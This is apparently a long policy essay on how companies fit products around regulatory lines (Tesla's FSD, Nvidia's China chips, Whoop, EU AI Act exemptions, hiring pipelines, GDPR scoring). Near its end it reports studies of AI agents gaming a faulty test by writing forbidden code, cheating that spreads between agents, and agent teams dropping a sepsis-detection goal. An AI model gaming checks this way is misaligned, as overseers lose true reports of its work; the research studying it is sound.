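The California DMV may use any relevant information to classify a car, including the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV added these examples to show companies what it might rely on. A manufacturer that tells the DMV one thing and its investors another now risks having its statements to investors used as evidence.

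The new definition is flawed because only its second sentence mentions the designer's goal. The first requires that the car already be capable of operating without a person's control or monitoring. In the proposal, as California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes it, both sentences mentioned the goal. A manufacturer could therefore argue that an unfinished car doesn't meet the first sentence and so falls outside the definition. The department's best reply is that the words about the goal would then have no effect.

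### Tesla's two descriptions of one product

Tesla sells an option called "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which steers, changes lanes and drives on city streets while the owner supervises. Tesla told the DMV that FSD would never be autonomous, a stronger claim than Uber's earlier argument that its cars were not yet autonomous.

In a letter of November 2020, Tesla listed things the test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris on the road. In December it added that the software would remain a Level 2 feature even after its release to all customers, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was saying that the cars would be capable of full autonomy within the year. When California DMV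 officials asked a director of Autopilot software about this, their memo recorded that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

Tesla made a third claim on its website, which from May 2021 described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The product would have been hard to call driver assistance if the DMV had judged it by that sentence.

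The DMV accepted the letters. Hawkins reported for The Verge in January 2022 that the agency was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the test version, but it did not bring FSD into the permit system. Tesla did little testing that counted as autonomous under the state's rules. According to Electrek, Tesla claimed to test on private roads in California and in other states that did not require the same disclosures.

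The DMV instead pursued the advertising. It filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences, in November 2023 by its own account, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. On 16 December, California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. The department permanently stayed the manufacturer's suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer's suspension would begin.

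This decision depended on Tesla's own classification of its cars. The advertising was false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, which also meant they didn't need a permit. Tesla therefore had to change how it described the cars to customers but could keep the description it gave the regulator.

Tesla had already renamed the option "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It also went to court to overturn the ruling, complaining that it had been baselessly portrayed as a fraud (Heise, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). In a separate case in October, a federal appeals court threw out an order letting Californian customers pursue their self-driving claims as a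 class (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). In Europe, Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

Electrek (2026) quotes the administrative judge's ruling as placing Tesla's product names in a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". This comes close to a finding on motive, but it is about misleading customers and does not establish that Tesla described FSD as Level 2 to avoid a permit. That description was accurate as long as the software needed supervision.

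The classification still matters to Tesla's business. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a human safety driver in every car and runs on an ordinary charter licence, the kind a limousine company holds. It adds that Tesla is not on the state's list of companies with permits for autonomous passenger services. Because the service does not count as autonomous, the earlier restrictions on driverless cars at airports never applied to it, and it has had permission to serve San José airport since October 2025. Under this arrangement, however, Tesla can't remove the driver.

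New York officials accepted an argument like Uber's in September 2026. Tesla's Cybercab is a taxi designed to have no steering wheel, but the company was testing versions in the city with a wheel and a person behind it. A spokesperson for the city's transport department said the system was not "autonomous" and needed no permit (Khalifeh, 2026, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). Under California's new definition, the answer could well be different, because operating without a driver is clearly a design goal of the car.

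Tesla does seek permits where it wants to run cars without drivers. In August 2026 Nevada authorised the company to operate up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the Las Vegas area in its first year (Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026)). California's DMV may now use this kind of report from another agency, but it would still have to show that the software in customers' cars in California has the same goal as the software in Tesla's taxis in Nevada.

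### Nvidia's chips for China

The evidence of motive is clearest for AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Under the main test, a chip was restricted only if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

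Processing performance here means trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing performance of 312 × 16, or 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it was restricted on both counts.

Nvidia slowed the links between chips and left their processing unchanged. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was the same kind of variant of the newer H100. The A800 was on the market by November 2022, about a month after the rule. Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*.

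| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Position under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Outside the 2022 limit, restricted from 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Outside the 2022 limit, restricted from 2023 |
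| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Outside the 2023 limits, licence required from April 2025 |

Large models are trained on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slower links leave the chips waiting. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less, and DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIS itself believed the modified chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

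According to BIS, on 17 October 2023 it dropped link speed from the measure and restricted any chip that exceeded either of two limits. The first was the old processing performance limit of 4,800. The second applied to chips with a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

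The new measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie and to BIS, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily. If Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters, each quarter would have had a performance of about 3,950, below 4,800, and a buyer could have ordered four. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would still have been 19.4 and it would have been restricted. Nvidia would have had to cut the design into ten to get each piece below 1,600, and connecting so many small chips takes time and power.

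BIS also required exporters to notify it about some less powerful chips. The requirement covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for this rule. The chip has a density of 2.9 and a performance of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold.

Nvidia designed the H20 closely around the new measure. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave the chip the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100. It also used faster memory than the H100's, because the limits did not cover memory. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training but good for answering users' requests, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory.

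Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would control the new chip the next day. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload*, an online history of the chip industry, likewise describes a cycle in which the government answered each workaround within six to twelve months. But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, 18 months after the rule it complied with. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion in stock and commitments it could no longer use.

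The government changed direction in the summer of 2025, when it agreed to license the H20. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue, and in January 2026 BIS wrote this into its policy. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS considers applications case by case if the chip's processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also show, among other things, that sales to China will not reduce supply in the United States. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened to stay within the law.

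Whether these chips count as relabelling depends on the chip. Each time, Nvidia changed the hardware and not only the description, as Chrysler did when it gave the PT Cruiser a flat floor. But the A800 and H800 kept nearly all the capability that worried the government, while the H20 lost most of its capacity for training. Nvidia was open about its reasons, telling reporters in 2022 that the A800 met the government's test. CSET says the chips were legal. When a rule sets a numerical limit, it is hard to blame a company for selling products that stay within it.

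### Software for doctors and wristbands for everyone else

American law exempts some health software from regulation as a medical device. Two of the exemptions, which Congress enacted in December 2016, depend largely on who uses the software and what its maker says it is for.

One covers software that supports a clinician's decision. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a device such as a heart monitor.
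- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Suppose a program reads a patient's record, suggests three drugs for high blood pressure and shows the guideline behind each. It can meet all four conditions. It fails the third if it sends its suggestions straight to the patient, and the fourth if it hides its reasoning, though neither change has to alter how it chooses the drugs. A doctor who merely passed on the suggestions would be what Yew and colleagues call a "human veneer".

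The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interpreted these conditions strictly in guidance of September 2022. It said that software giving one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was directing the doctor, not supporting them. A maker could respond by adding a second and third drug to the screen, even if the first was plainly the right one. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew from that position and said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

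The revision removes a reason to pad a list, but it relies more on doctors checking what they read, and the hiring experiments suggest that people often don't. Doctors' training and legal liability should make them more careful, but these don't give them more time to check.

The other exemption, for general wellness, covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA has a matching policy for low-risk products such as fitness trackers. The device rules cover a wristband that detects an irregular heartbeat but not one that only counts steps or estimates sleep.

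In 2025 Whoop, an American maker of fitness bands, introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrated it with readings from an ordinary cuff, the band gave a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure. Whoop presented this as wellness information, like its sleep and recovery figures. It had not asked the FDA to clear the feature, although it had obtained clearance for the band's heart-rhythm feature.

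The FDA sent Whoop a warning letter on 14 July 2025 about the company's blood pressure feature. The agency argued that an estimate of blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a medical device regardless of what Whoop called it or what disclaimers it added. The agency also thought the feature was not low-risk, because a falsely low reading could persuade someone with dangerous blood pressure that they were well.

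Whoop disputed the agency's authority and kept the feature available. It argued that a measurement doesn't become medical merely because doctors use it too, and that users could treat the figure as they treat their heart rate. Apple took the regulated route, and in September 2025 it obtained clearance for a watch feature that alerts people to signs of high blood pressure. Whoop's motive, like Uber's, is inferred. Its position was public and consistent, and it could have sincerely believed that the regulator had gone too far while also saving the cost of clearance.

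The FDA revised its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026, less than six months after the letter. Under the new version, a non-invasive wearable that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product if its maker intends the figures only for wellness, does not claim that the product diagnoses or manages a disease, and does not offer it as a substitute for a cleared device. If the figures look like clinical ones, the maker also needs evidence that they are valid.

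The guidance came close to what Whoop had asked for. The letter had treated the product's function as decisive, because any estimate of blood pressure pointed to a medical use. The guidance made the maker's description count again, which is simpler for companies but gives them more reason to word it carefully. The main protection left is the requirement for evidence, which addresses the harm described in the letter more directly than a label would. But makers don't have to show the FDA that evidence before selling the product.

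### Which lines moved, and how fast

| Case | Did the move fit the line as written? | What happened to the line | Time until the line moved | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Disputed; the DMV said no and no court ruled | California made a monitoring employee irrelevant, then added the design goal | By 2022 at the latest; over nine years for the design goal | Inferred |
| Tesla's FSD, 2020 | Yes, in the DMV's view, though the advertising broke the law | California added the design goal | More than five years | Inferred for the permit; a finding of intent for the advertising |
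| Nvidia's A800 and H800, 2022 | Yes | BIS replaced link speed with performance density | About 11 months from the A800's appearance | Documented |
| Nvidia's H20 | Yes | The government required a licence, then relaxed the policy | 18 months from the 2023 rule | Documented |
| Whoop, 2025 | No, in the FDA's view | The FDA largely accepted such products | Under six months from the letter | Inferred |

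Nvidia's moves are the clearest example of lawful compliance in the table, and they drew two of the faster responses from regulators. BIS can change export limits without asking for comments, and it can impose a licence requirement on a single company's product by letter. The DMV took comments on its new rules three times between April 2025 and February 2026 before adopting them. Part of the difference in speed is political, since the US government treats China's access to chips as a matter of national security. A regulator that follows ordinary procedures will usually be behind if it meets a new workaround every year.

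BIS fixed its first mistake within about a year by choosing another number, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within it. California's new definition took much longer, but a manufacturer can't escape it by adjusting a specification, because it depends on what the manufacturer is trying to build. The definition is also less certain. A company developing advanced driver assistance may not know whether its ambitions for the next model make the present one autonomous, whereas an exporter could check the H20 against BIS's figures by calculation.

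The boundaries also moved in both directions. The FDA and, in 2026, BIS loosened their rules after companies had pressed against them. The companies were not necessarily wrong to press, since a regulator may learn from a workaround that it drew its line in a bad place. The FDA's earlier objection to single recommendations probably did more to change screen layouts than to protect patients. But a company that expects a regulator to loosen a rule has less reason to comply while it waits. Whoop kept selling its feature for the six months between the FDA's letter and the looser rules, and its users had no more evidence that the figures were accurate than before the letter.

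These cases are probably a poor sample of relabelling. Uber's cars were on public streets, Nvidia publishes the specifications of its chips, and Whoop advertised its feature to customers, so regulators and journalists could compare the product with the rule. An employer that decides its software falls outside New York's Local Law 144 leaves no such public evidence. Successful relabelling inside a company would rarely reach a table like this one, so the documented cases are little help in estimating how common relabelling is.

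## Can a harmful whole be made of exempt parts?

Uber's cars, Nvidia's chips and Whoop's wristband were each a single product that a regulator could compare with a rule. When a system is split into several products, the regulator has to examine each one, and each may be as harmless as its supplier claims. A customer can still connect them into a system that rejects job applicants. The EU AI Act leaves room for this because it exempts some systems in high-risk areas based on the task each one performs.

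### Four exemptions and an override

An AI system with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) lifts that classification if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. In the European Commission's *Article 6*, the official text online, any one of four conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
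- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and its provider does not mean it to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that belongs to a listed use.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe profiling as automated processing of personal data that aims to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting which people would make good employees is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily.

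The July 2026 amendment did not change the four conditions or the override, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026) shows. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and must register the system in the EU database. The amending regulation (EUR-Lex) kept both duties but simplified registration.

Providers assess their own systems. The Commission wants them to read the exemption conditions narrowly but does not expect a separate check of how risky the system is, so a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or a refinement of finished work.

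### A hiring pipeline in four parts

Suppose the retailer with 1,000 applications for 20 jobs buys four tools from four suppliers and connects them. A résumé parser turns each application into a database record of jobs, dates and qualifications. A pattern checker compares the records with the company's past hiring and flags any applicant who departs from the pattern. A summariser writes a paragraph about each applicant and mentions any flag. A general-purpose agent puts the paragraphs in order and sends interview invitations to the first 100 people. No recruiter looks at an application before the interviews.

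The result is a composite system, meaning several pieces of software that together carry out one task. It is also an agent pipeline, because one of the pieces is an AI agent and they pass work to each other. The agent, which starts the other three tools and combines their results, is the orchestrator.

The parser has the best claim to an exemption. The Commission's draft exempts an almost identical tool, which organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but mistakenly cites the condition for preparatory work, which makes no difference because one condition is enough.) The parser does not profile anybody, because it records facts without judging them. It can still harm applicants. If it cannot read a foreign diploma, it may leave the field empty, and the later tools will then treat the applicant as unqualified.

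The supplier sells the pattern checker for audits, where it reads anonymised records of past hiring decisions and reports inconsistencies. The draft exempts such a tool, though if it also rated the recruiters, it would be profiling them and would lose the exemption. The retailer, however, runs the checker on live applicants before anyone has made a decision, so there is no completed human assessment to check and the third condition is not met. Under the draft, such a tool also must not infer criteria from old decisions and use them to propose new assessments. And because the checker now judges identifiable people by their resemblance to earlier recruits, it is probably profiling them.

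Whether the summariser is exempt depends on what it writes. The Commission accepts purely descriptive work as preparatory, such as putting degrees into standard categories, but not a recommendation or an evaluation of the particular case. Colorado's stricter clause on summaries draws much the same line. The retailer's summariser does not rate applicants, so its supplier can argue for an exemption. But when it repeats the checker's flag, the summary includes the checker's judgement.

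The agent's supplier does not need any of the four conditions. It sells the agent for general office work and consistently excludes hiring in its documents, so the agent has no listed use. In the pipeline, however, the agent ranks applicants and determines who gets an interview, which none of the conditions covers. The draft exempts a tool that only schedules interviews, so sending the invitations would be harmless if somebody else had chosen the recipients.

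| Part | As its supplier sells it | Condition it could meet alone | In the retailer's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé parser | Turns résumés into records | Narrow procedural task | Same task; still exempt if judged alone |
| Pattern checker | Audits past decisions on anonymised data | Detecting patterns | Flags live applicants; condition fails and it probably profiles |
| Summariser | Condenses applications without rating them | Preparatory task | Arguably exempt, but repeats the checker's flags |
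| General-purpose agent | Office work, with hiring excluded | None needed, since it has no listed use | Ranks applicants; no condition fits and it profiles |

Treated as one system, the pipeline would clearly be high-risk, because it filters job applications and chooses whom to interview, which are listed uses, and evaluates people using their personal data. A company that sold the four tools as one hiring product would be the provider of a high-risk system. Here the retailer connected the tools, so the classification depends on whether the law treats them as one system, as the Commission's draft would.

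### Where the profiling override works

The override works well when one tool both handles personal data and evaluates the person. The checker does this when the retailer runs it on live applicants, and the agent does it when it ranks them by suitability. A supplier that sold either tool for that purpose could not use any of the four conditions, however narrowly it described the task.

But the override only cancels an exemption and cannot add a system to the list of high-risk uses, so it does not affect a supplier that sells its agent for general office work. The duties may fall on the retailer instead, as they may fall on a school that marks essays with a general writing assistant.

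The override can also miss a pipeline in which different tools handle personal data and evaluation. Suppose the retailer uses the checker as its supplier intended, on anonymised past decisions, and learns that it has rarely hired people with a career gap of more than a year. A manager then writes a rule in ordinary software that moves everyone with such a gap to the bottom of the list. The override doesn't apply to the parser, which handles personal data but evaluates nobody, to the checker, which evaluates decisions but uses no personal data, or to the sorting rule, which evaluates people but contains no AI. Applicants who took time off to raise children still do as badly as if an AI system had ranked them.

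An employer could always have written such a rule, and the Act deliberately excludes ordinary software. But without the parser, someone would have had to read 1,000 résumés to apply the rule.

The paperwork would not reveal the pipeline either. A supplier that relies on an exemption must record the system's intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anybody. None of these items covers the other tools that a customer might connect. An official searching the EU database might find separate entries for the parser, the checker and the summariser, and none for the agent. National authorities can fine a supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the duties, but all four suppliers described their own products correctly.

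### Why two passing scores can give a failing total

Testing outcomes seems a better safeguard than listing exempt tasks, but it has a similar weakness if each supplier tests only its own tool. Bias audits under New York's Local Law 144 report impact ratios (one group's selection rate divided by another's), and the four-fifths rule sets the warning level at 0.8.

Suppose that 1,600 men and 1,600 women apply to a large employer over a year, and that two tools screen them in turn.

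| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,600 | 1,600 | |
| Pass the first tool | 800 (50%) | 680 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Pass the second tool, out of those left | 400 (50%) | 289 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Pass both, out of all applicants | 25% | 18.1% | 0.72 |

Both tools are above 0.8, but the process as a whole is well below it. The ratios multiply because the selection rates do. If m₁ and m₂ are the men's pass rates at the two stages, and w₁ and w₂ the women's, the overall impact ratio is

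(w₁ × w₂) ÷ (m₁ × m₂) = (w₁ ÷ m₁) × (w₂ ÷ m₂)

which is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. Four such stages would give 0.52. For a four-stage process to reach 0.8 overall, the stages must average about 0.946, so four tools with a respectable 0.94 each would fail together.

The calculation holds only if the second ratio describes the people who passed the first stage. A supplier will more likely test its tool on a fresh sample of applicants, so the calculated overall ratio can be too low or too high. If both tools screen for the same qualification, the second rejects almost no one who passed the first, and the overall ratio stays near 0.85. If the second tool disadvantages women more among the remaining applicants than among applicants in general, the overall ratio falls below 0.72.

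Combining tools can also reduce a disparity. If the first tool selects women at 0.75 times the rate of men and the second selects them at 1.2 times the rate, the overall ratio is 0.9. A regulator that banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8 would break up a process that selects men and women at nearly the same rate. But the women whom the first tool wrongly rejected gain nothing from the second tool's preference for other women.

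### When fair parts combine fairly

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied the general problem in *Fairness Under Composition*, using a definition of fairness that protects individuals. For each task, a number between 0 and 1 measures how different two people are. A classifier, meaning software that sorts people into outcomes, is fair if any two people's chances of an outcome differ by no more than that number. Two equally qualified applicants have a difference of 0, so they must have the same chance.

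Their main example is online advertising. A job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for the only advertising space on a page. Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Anna is much more likely than Ben to buy household goods, so the other advertiser bids for her with probability 0.8 and for him with probability 0.2. Both advertisers are fair by the definition.

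Now suppose the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both bid. Anna sees the job advertisement only if that advertiser does not bid and the job advertiser does, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. For Ben the probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so he is four times as likely to see the advertisement, although they are equally qualified for the job.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that this problem is general. For any two tasks on which people differ, there are classifiers that are fair on their own but unfair when they compete, whatever rule settles the ties. The theorem does not show how common such combinations are, but Dwork and Ilvento cite studies of real advertising, including one in which heavy demand for some groups' attention skewed the delivery of advertisements meant to be gender-neutral.

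They also found a simple repair, in which the page picks one advertiser at random and runs only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Anna and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.25. Neither advertiser has to change anything, though the space will sometimes stay empty.

A hiring pipeline works differently, because an applicant has to pass every stage, whereas someone applying to several employers needs only one success. Suppose one person has a chance p of passing each of two independent stages, and another has a chance q. The gap between their overall chances of success is (p − q) × (p + q) if they must pass both stages, and (p − q) × (2 − p − q) if passing either is enough.

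| Chances at each stage | Gap at one stage | Gap if both are needed | Gap if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Neither arrangement is always safer, so Dwork and Ilvento found no general guarantee for such combinations, only particular cases that stay fair. In the second row, where both stages are needed, the gap between the two people's chances shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, but the ratio between them falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A process that hires very few people can therefore look fair by the difference in chances and very unfair by the impact ratio.

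The order in which the agent assesses applicants also matters. If the retailer's agent invited suitable applicants as their summaries arrived until it had filled 100 places, early applicants would have an advantage, and people with friends at the company tend to hear of jobs first. Dwork and Ilvento propose assessing applicants in random order.

Testing by group can miss people the groups do not describe. An employer may find equal results by race and by sex even though mothers of one race do badly. The retailer's rule about career gaps could have this effect, and the law may forbid the employer to ask who has children. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably show whether a system is fair or unfair.

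### Nine agents and one sepsis detector

Three studies from autumn 2026 compared single AI agents with groups of them. None tested a commercial pipeline with parts from different suppliers, so the studies show how groups can go wrong but not how often commercial products do.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager agent split the work into eight modules and eight coding agents wrote one each. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

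The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least 27 × $4,000 plus 73 × $500, or $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one they gave up, usually in about 30 runs of each arrangement.

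With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer that tested a model's teams on only one of these tasks would have learned little about how they did on the other.

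To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than the single agent to try the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own modules. Allowing for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's lead from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

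Peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one agent the authority to change any module to meet it.

The hiring pipeline resembles this team in that each part has its own job and no part is responsible for the whole result. But the nine agents all ran on the same model, shared one workspace and worked for one operator. All five models in the study were Anthropic's, and two of the four researchers work there. The researchers also designed the goals to conflict, so that software that missed more patients saved more money. A commercial product may not face such a stark choice. The remedy might be hard to copy, since the parser's supplier is unlikely to let another company's agent rewrite its code.

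### Agents that work for different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents acting for separate users who want the same thing, such as an appointment at a full clinic. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, they compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone.

When researchers shared a computing budget, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As Sonnet 5's teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

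The clinic is closer to the hiring pipeline, because the agent that makes the booking may need facts that other agents hold. When each patient gave all the details in one call, teams running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the coordinator. When the same facts arrived over two to five calls, the teams' rate fell to 44.9% and the coordinator's to 70.2%. Missing facts explained only some of the failures. For 57% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed when the facts were spread over several calls, the acting agent had every relevant fact and still did not book them.

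Failures also occurred because agents often ordered before reading their messages. In scenarios about group meals and travel, one user made a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always received the request, but had read it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers then reran failed episodes. With Opus 5, 46% succeeded on a plain rerun, and 73% succeeded when the platform blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages.

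Simple instructions worked even better at the clinic. Opus 5's teams reached 95.3% when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, use information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without those instructions. A group of agents therefore does not necessarily do worse than one.

These agents served users with competing wishes, whereas all four hiring tools serve the retailer, so the evidence about conflict does not apply to the pipeline. The evidence about hand-offs is more relevant, since an agent that ranks applicants before it has received every summary could make the same kind of mistake.

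### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

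When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference came from the instructions. The teams had been told that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents the same instruction, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such instruction. Rejecting the cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

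The effect varied widely between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Three rounds after the cheating first spread, the share of agents cheating had risen from 11% to 30%. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always persist.

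Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test. The retailer's parser and summariser have no such test to cheat on, and they do not read each other's past work. The agent is more exposed if the retailer lets it consult a log of earlier rankings that shows which ones recruiters accepted. It could then copy an accepted ranking that broke the retailer's rules. A supplier that had tested its agent alone, without such a log, would not have seen this.

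## How have courts treated decisions split between companies?

Each supplier in the hiring pipeline could say that somebody else rejected the applicants. A German credit agency made the same argument under European data protection law, and an American software vendor is making it now. Courts in Luxembourg and San Francisco have so far been unsympathetic, but in both cases one company's output seemed to largely determine the outcome.

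### How a score can escape Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data.

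Suppose a credit agency calculates a score and sends it to a bank, where an employee refuses a loan. The agency can argue that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated because its employee made it. If both are right, Article 22 applies to neither, even though the employee did little more than read the score.

### SCHUFA and the loan applicant

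A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

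The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act. OQ then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score was itself a decision. The Court answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

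The judges worked through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the judges looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score. It made no difference that the lender's staff might have acted on it later.
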